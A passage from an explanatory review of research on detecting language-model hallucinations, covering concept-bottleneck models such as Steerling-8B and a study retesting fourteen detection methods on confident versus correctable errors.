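| Iberian history | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Family relationships | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
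| Unnamed channel | | | 2.5 | | 1.4 |
| **Logit** | | | **9.0** | | **7.5** |

If "Urraca" and "Dulce" were the only two candidates, the model would give "Urraca" a probability of 82%. The logit for "Urraca" is 1.5 points higher than the logit for "Dulce", but the named concepts supply only 0.4 of those points, and the unnamed channel supplies the rest. The prediction is therefore less readable than the named concepts' 72% share of the "Urraca" logit suggests.

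The list of concepts would also have been the same, in the same order, if the model had answered "Dulce". All three concepts fit the question, and they fit Urraca of Castile too, because she was Afonso's wife.

### A bottleneck added to Llama

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned the result on four collections of short texts. The concepts were the categories that came with each collection, which for news articles were world, sport, business and technology. The largest set had 14 categories.

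The model could learn to ignore the named concepts and rely instead on an unnamed layer that runs alongside the concept layer. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while training the unnamed layer to keep the classifier from doing better than chance.

They then set one concept to a high value and checked whether the model wrote the matching kind of text. The table shows how often it did, with and without this adversarial training. It also shows perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower values suggest more fluent writing.

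| Texts | Steering success | Same, no adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity, ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Without the adversarial training, the concept labels were still accurate, but changing a concept often had little effect on the text, so accurate labels don't guarantee that the concepts influence what a model writes. Sun and colleagues describe the concept model's perplexity as similar to the ordinary model's, although it nearly doubled for Yelp reviews. The concept layer's accuracy in identifying a text's category was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinary Llama model fine-tuned for the task.

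The same team built a chatbot with four concepts, two for whether a request is harmless or harmful and two for the kind of reply. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy. This gives a warning about the request before the chatbot answers, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer will be true.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built Steerling-8B:

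1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages. The team grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which led to a library of 33,732 labels. Nearly all of them are topics, and a few describe matters such as tone.
2. A smaller model used these labels to annotate the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.
3. Steerling learned to fill in masked tokens and to predict the labels of each passage. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion with more mathematics and code.

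The labels apply to whole passages, so training does not specify which words express a concept. If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three masked tokens, the model's probability that the passage contains it is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.1\approx0.93$. The labeling does not check whether a passage's statements are true.

Steerling is a diffusion model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts with every position masked, and the model repeatedly fills the position where it is most confident. It can therefore write a name before the words around it, and a warning about the name could appear before the model writes the rest of the sentence.

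The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters. It splits the hidden state into three parts, each of which contributes to every logit:

$$\ell_y=\hat{k}\cdot W_y+\hat{u}\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, combines 101,196 concepts that the model forms without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for any token.

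Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the chat version. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they do not show what share passes through the named ones. They also add up the absolute values of the contributions. If the named concepts contributed +5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual +1, the measure would be 90%, even though the residual would supply half of the final logit of 2.

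The three parts always add up to the original hidden state because the residual is defined as the remainder. This would be true even if the concepts explained nothing, so the exact sum alone is not evidence that they matter. During training, the team randomly switched off part of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

The effect of removing the residual depends on whether it is removed before or after training. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. But when the team trained a smaller model without a residual, its HellaSwag score plateaued at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model that had one.

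Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2%, Llama 3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%, but all three used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The chat version was further behind, scoring 33.6% on six tests compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. These gaps reflect the effect of the concept module as well as differences in compute, data and design.

To isolate the module's effect on performance, Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without it on the same backbone at three sizes. Average accuracy on five tests was almost the same. In the later scaling study, Madsen and colleagues describe the performance penalty as a small offset that does not grow with scale. Their largest matched models used less than half a percent of Steerling's training compute, so the penalty at Steerling's full size is an extrapolation.

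### What a reader can learn from the concepts

A display of concepts could be useful for three different purposes, and the published tests mostly address the first:

- A person can see which concepts influenced a word.
- A person can see that the evidence for a statement is weak.
- The display predicts that a statement is false.

Some evidence supports the first claim. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a paper on the theory of such designs, reports that suppressing a group of concepts in Steerling reduced the probability of the associated tokens to nearly zero, while injecting the group raised it. This shows that the concepts can affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the displayed scores explain an unedited answer, because the injections were made in early layers and so changed much of the later computation.

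Steering also needed special training. In a late pretraining checkpoint, many less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers injected them. They then trained the model to respond to injections. The improved model scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing well. With the earlier checkpoint, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

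Neither paper tests whether readers can recognize weak evidence. A small contribution does not necessarily mean weak support, since only differences between candidate words affect their probabilities. Steerling's standard display also adds up contributions over a whole passage, typically of 150 tokens or more. A passage with one false name and five true ones would get a single list of topics, which would not identify the false name.

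The third claim is the one that matters for early warning, but these tests cover only concept recognition, steering, fluency and general ability, not hallucination detection. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts, but that figure measures detection of a topic's presence, and a model that recognizes "medieval royalty" perfectly could still name the wrong queen.

### The case for readable designs

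Madsen and colleagues argue that tools applied after training can be misleading because nobody trained the model to make the tools' explanations valid. For example, a probe can show that a hidden state contains information without showing that the model uses it. This is a serious problem for explaining an answer, but it matters less for warning of errors, because a probe can predict errors from information that the model ignores.

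Another advantage of named concepts is that their labels are fixed before training, whereas sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different features. Users can also act on the concepts they find. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces a harmful output to the concepts behind it and then suppresses them. Suppression is useful against outputs such as instructions for explosives, where the topic itself is the problem. But a false answer about Afonso's mother has the same topic as the true one, so suppressing "medieval royalty" would make both less likely.

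Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. If one of them names Dulce as Afonso's mother, a reader could catch the error. But Madsen and colleagues say that the search finds similar passages, not the ones that caused the answer. A passage about Afonso and his wife Urraca might rank highly and seem to support the false answer.

### Unnamed channels and misleading labels

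The unnamed parts of these models are an obvious weakness, since the information that determines an output may be there. Guide Labs replies that people can study and name the unnamed concepts later. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company describes finding thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. This makes the unnamed parts easier to interpret, but the names are added after training, as they are for features extracted from ordinary models.

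Training also penalizes overlap between named and unnamed concepts. The measured overlap rose from 1.5 in the base model to 2.9 in the chat version, which people would be most likely to ask factual questions.

A named concept can also mislead because its score may contain information that its label leaves out, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's own scores with the correct labels early in training. *The Standard Interpretable Model* notes that such models learn the meaning of their concepts through a training penalty, so the architecture does not guarantee that meaning. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training on labels could make a model look interpretable even if the displayed concepts do not drive its decisions. The intervention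 tests only partly address this concern.

Language models write the labels. To check them, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most strongly associated with a concept and asked whether they formed a recognizable idea. For 100 concepts, 55% of responses were yes, 27% were borderline and 17% were no. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5, and that of labels written by other people 3.50. So the labels are usually reasonable, but this does not show that a concept is active for the right reason in a given answer. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose estimating how reliable each machine-written label is and using that estimate in training. Their method is for classification and estimates uncertainty about the labels, not about the model's factual statements.

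In the Afonso example, every concept is active for a good reason and the answer is still wrong, so better labels would not solve the problem. Facts often depend on a relation between particular people or things, which a list of topics leaves out. Madsen and colleagues define interpretability as a guarantee about specified kinds of attribution, which does not cover whether the answer is true.

### The comparison that is missing

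Researchers could test whether a readable model gives better warnings by training two models of the same size on the same text, one with a concept module and one without. They would ask both models the same questions, mark the confident false statements, and train three detectors to catch them. Two would be probes, one on each model's hidden states, and the third would use only the named concept scores. The test questions should come from subjects absent from the detectors' training data.

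Researchers should set each detector's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, say 10%, and then compare the share of false statements each one catches. The two models would make different errors, so they should also report results for the questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, a less accurate model could seem to have the better detector just because its errors were easier to spot.

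The model computes the named scores from its hidden state, so they cannot contain information about an error that the hidden state lacks. A good enough probe on the same model's hidden states should therefore detect errors at least as well on familiar questions. The concept module could still help if training with it made errors easier to detect. Named inputs might also make a bad detector easier to spot. If most of the detector's weight were on "medieval royalty", a researcher could see that it had learned to flag a difficult subject, which is hard to notice in a probe on thousands of unlabeled numbers.

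A separate trial would have to test readers. One group would see only the answers, and another would also see their concepts and retrieved passages. Researchers would compare how many false statements each group caught and how many true ones it wrongly doubted. A list of sensible concepts might even make readers trust a false answer more.

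## Fourteen methods tested on confident errors alone

Most of the tests described so far score a detector on all wrong answers together, so a good score may come mainly from errors the model was openly unsure about, which are the least dangerous for a reader. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They first sorted the wrong answers by whether the model ever expressed doubt and whether rewording the question ever produced the right answer.

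### How researchers use the word

The team first audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% count any factual error, 21% count departures from a source document, and 4% count contradictions within a response. Of the 32 papers that use the confident-error definition, the audit lists 15 that treat hallucination and uncertainty as at least partly different things.

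Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors before telling them the study's hypotheses. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Nineteen considered it important to classify errors by availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it. Yet most of the audited papers that called for outside knowledge did not check whether different wording would fix the errors.

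The audit covers only papers with the word in the title, so it leaves out much of the research on calibration and abstention, whose authors may be more careful about the difference.

### One question, three labels

To label an error, the researchers ask the same question many times without adding hints, varying the wording, the surrounding instructions and the sampling settings. In this invented example, three models give the same wrong answer to the original question.

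| Version of the question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the mother of Afonso II of Portugal? | Urraca | Urraca | Urraca |
| Which woman gave birth to Afonso II of Portugal? | Urraca | Beatrice | Urraca |
| Name the mother of Portugal's King Afonso II. | Dulce | Urraca | Urraca |
| The original, plus "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | Urraca | Urraca | I don't know |
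| **Label** | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | UNK |

Model 1's error is labelled a semantic illusion because one version produced the right answer. The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Model 2 never gives the right answer or expresses doubt, so its error is a confabulation, even though the wrong name changes. Model 3 is never right but expresses doubt once, so its label is UNK, for expressed uncertainty. If it had also answered "Dulce" once, the label would have been semantic illusion, because a right answer takes priority over doubt.

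This meaning of "confabulation" conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' definition, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The rest of this section therefore uses *correctable errors* for semantic illusions and *persistent errors* for Kim and colleagues' confabulations.

Each label describes how a model answers across all versions of a question, not how it worded one answer. A user who asked the original question would have received a plain "Urraca" from all three models, including the one labeled UNK.

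### What rewording reveals about knowledge

The full test combined 30 paraphrases with three or four instructions and five sampling settings. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels, whose agreement with the labels from the full set was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Trying more versions can change an error's label from persistent to correctable but never the reverse, so the number of persistent errors is an upper limit.

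Kim and colleagues treat a correctable error as a sign that the model has stored the fact and can retrieve it. They checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable by adding information, but this check doesn't rule out answers that are correct by chance. Suppose a model has no information about a question and picks at random from ten equally likely answers. It has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 96% chance in 30.

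Right answers were uncommon even for correctable errors. On the median such question, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). Many of these errors would probably fail the stricter test of Simhi and colleagues, who required six right answers out of six.

A persistent error also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of these facts. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not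 recall directly.

Kim and colleagues' paraphrases add no such context, and most of their instructions ask for the answer alone, so some of the persistent errors might disappear if the models could reason before answering. Repeated sampling can also miss a right answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model's internal computation ranked the right answer above the wrong ones, but the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

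### What "I don't know" did to the results

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with no documents or web access. To make sure the 14 methods ran as intended, Kim and colleagues asked the original authors to conduct the experiments. Seven of the methods estimate the model's uncertainty.

The team labeled the errors twice, first using three instructions that asked only for an answer, then adding a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Adding the fourth instruction cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of all errors and raised the UNK share from 2% to 32%.

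The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that were left, compared with 34.2% under the first labeling. It would be easy to conclude that the invitation made confident errors harder to detect. But the detectors saw only the original question both times, so the answers they judged did not change. Multiplying each label's share by its miss rate makes this visible:

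| Per 100 errors | First labeling: errors | Missed | Second labeling: errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 62 | 22.1 | 64 | 23.0 |
| Persistent | 36 | 12.3 | 4 | 2.0 |
| UNK | 2 | 0.5 | 32 | 9.9 |
| **Total** | 100 | about 35 | 100 | about 35 |

The detectors missed about 35 errors in 100 under either labeling, but the second labeling separated a small group of errors that were hard to detect from a larger, easier group. The detectors missed 31% of errors when the model would have admitted doubt if invited, compared with 50.4% when it stood by its answer in every version. The 50.4% figure describes about two missed errors in every 100 and varies widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

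Under the first labeling, which has far more persistent errors, the detectors missed 34.2% of persistent errors and 35.6% of correctable ones. Across all 14 methods, detection was 6% lower for persistent errors. Neither comparison suggests that persistent errors are much harder to detect in general.

The same relabeling affects the paper's claim that hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven detectors' average scores were highest for UNK questions under both labelings, at 0.61 and 0.57. Persistent errors averaged 0.54 and 0.42, and correctable errors 0.43 and 0.42. Kim and colleagues count high scores for UNK questions as a failure, because an answer that admits doubt is not a hallucination.

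But at least 30 of the 32 UNK errors in the second labeling had been persistent errors in the first, so the model had expressed no doubt when it answered the original question. A user would have read a confident false answer, and a high score would have been a useful warning. These scores may be better evidence that detectors pick up doubt that a model has not expressed.

### How much the wording matters

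An "I don't know" may also reflect the instruction more than real doubt. In the second labeling, an error is marked UNK if the model never answers the question correctly and says "I don't know" even once. Some small models abstain on almost anything when the prompt allows it, as Llama 3 8B did in the tests by Zong and colleagues. With the same prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right.

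*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of wording from that of the stated stakes. Moon told 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. On average, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, moving the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

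OLMo 3 7B abstained on almost all of the 500 questions at every threshold. When Moon made it answer them, it got about a third right. Other open models reacted less strongly to the same line, which raised Phi-4's abstention rate from 16% to 40%.

The drop from 36% to 4% may therefore be specific to the two models and the wording of one instruction. Current models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, compares models on SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA. Two of the three frontier models in the comparison guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais 3 models usually abstained. Nobody has applied Kim and colleagues' labels to models of this kind, so we don't know what share of their errors would persist.

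### Verbal, semantic and internal signals

Kim and colleagues grouped the seven uncertainty-based methods by the signal they use. The two verbal methods were best at detecting UNK and worst at detecting persistent errors, which by definition contain no words of doubt. The three semantic methods, which compare the meanings of several answers, corrected more of the correctable errors than the other two groups. The four methods that read the model's internal activity were best of the three groups at detecting persistent errors, and detected those more often than correctable ones.

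These groups are very small and overlap. One method counts as both semantic and internal. Another, the uncertainty head of Shelmanov and colleagues, counts as both verbal and internal, although it uses attention and token probabilities, not hedges in the text. The verbal group has only one other method, so we can learn little from the comparison about verbal signals in general.

The scores also cover only wrong answers. A detector that flagged every answer would catch every error, and the study doesn't report false alarm rates. One group of methods might therefore look better than another just because it flags more answers. Comparing error types within a method is safer because the threshold stays the same. The finding that internal signals detect persistent errors better than correctable ones is therefore more convincing than the finding that they outperform verbal signals.

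An earlier study avoids this problem by using AUROC, which takes correct answers into account. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at errors that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 sampled answers, and compared them with errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
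| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The trivia probe plus one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers selected errors where the model's answers did not disagree. The probes did better than the other single-model signals but still lost much of their accuracy. The last row adds a probe on a different model, Qwen2.5 14B, as it reads Llama's answer. This helps because models often repeat different errors. Of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also found that varying errors became rarer in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but repeated errors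 did not.

Internal signals did better on persistent errors in one study and worse on repeated errors in the other. These results may not conflict, because a persistent error need not be a repeated one. A model that has never learned a birthday may give a different wrong date for every paraphrase of the question, and that ignorance could be easy to detect inside the model.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give evidence for such a difference. They sorted errors by how much the model relied on the person or thing in the question. They measured this by blocking the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt and recording how far the output probabilities moved. If the probabilities moved more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as association-driven. For example, a model might say that Barack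 Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together. For a little-known name, a model may produce a plausible city, and blocking the name then changes little.

In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors caught the second kind well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. On association-driven errors they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, the low end of which is no better than chance. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the second kind and 33% of the association-driven errors. Part of this gap comes from how the errors were sorted, since the association-driven ones were picked out for resembling correct answers in one respect. However, Cheang and colleagues also found the resemblance when they disturbed hidden states directly, a test they had not used for sorting.

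Association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Internal signals may therefore detect the persistent errors Kim and colleagues studied mainly when the model lacks the fact, and miss them when a strong association leads the model to a wrong answer, as in knowledge overshadowing. Testing this would require applying both sets of labels to the same questions.

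### Correcting persistent errors

The uncertainty-based methods that also try to correct answers fixed about 30% of the correctable errors they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Kim and colleagues compared methods that act at three stages. Those that add external knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, but those that intervene while the model writes or after it has finished corrected almost none.

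Even the 20% is a share of only the errors that a method flagged, so a method that flagged 60 of 100 persistent errors would correct 12. The figure averages just three methods, one of which comes from a study of editing the facts stored in a model. All three stages did worse on persistent errors than on correctable ones. This is surprising for external knowledge, which should supply missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often doesn't contain the fact the model needs. The results also leave out how many correct answers the methods made wrong.

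The researchers recommend trying a few rewordings before turning to outside knowledge. That makes sense when studying a model on questions with known answers, but a chatbot can't identify which of its answers is correct. If five of 30 paraphrases produce the correct answer, "Dulce", and the other 25 produce "Urraca", choosing the most common answer would give the user the wrong queen.
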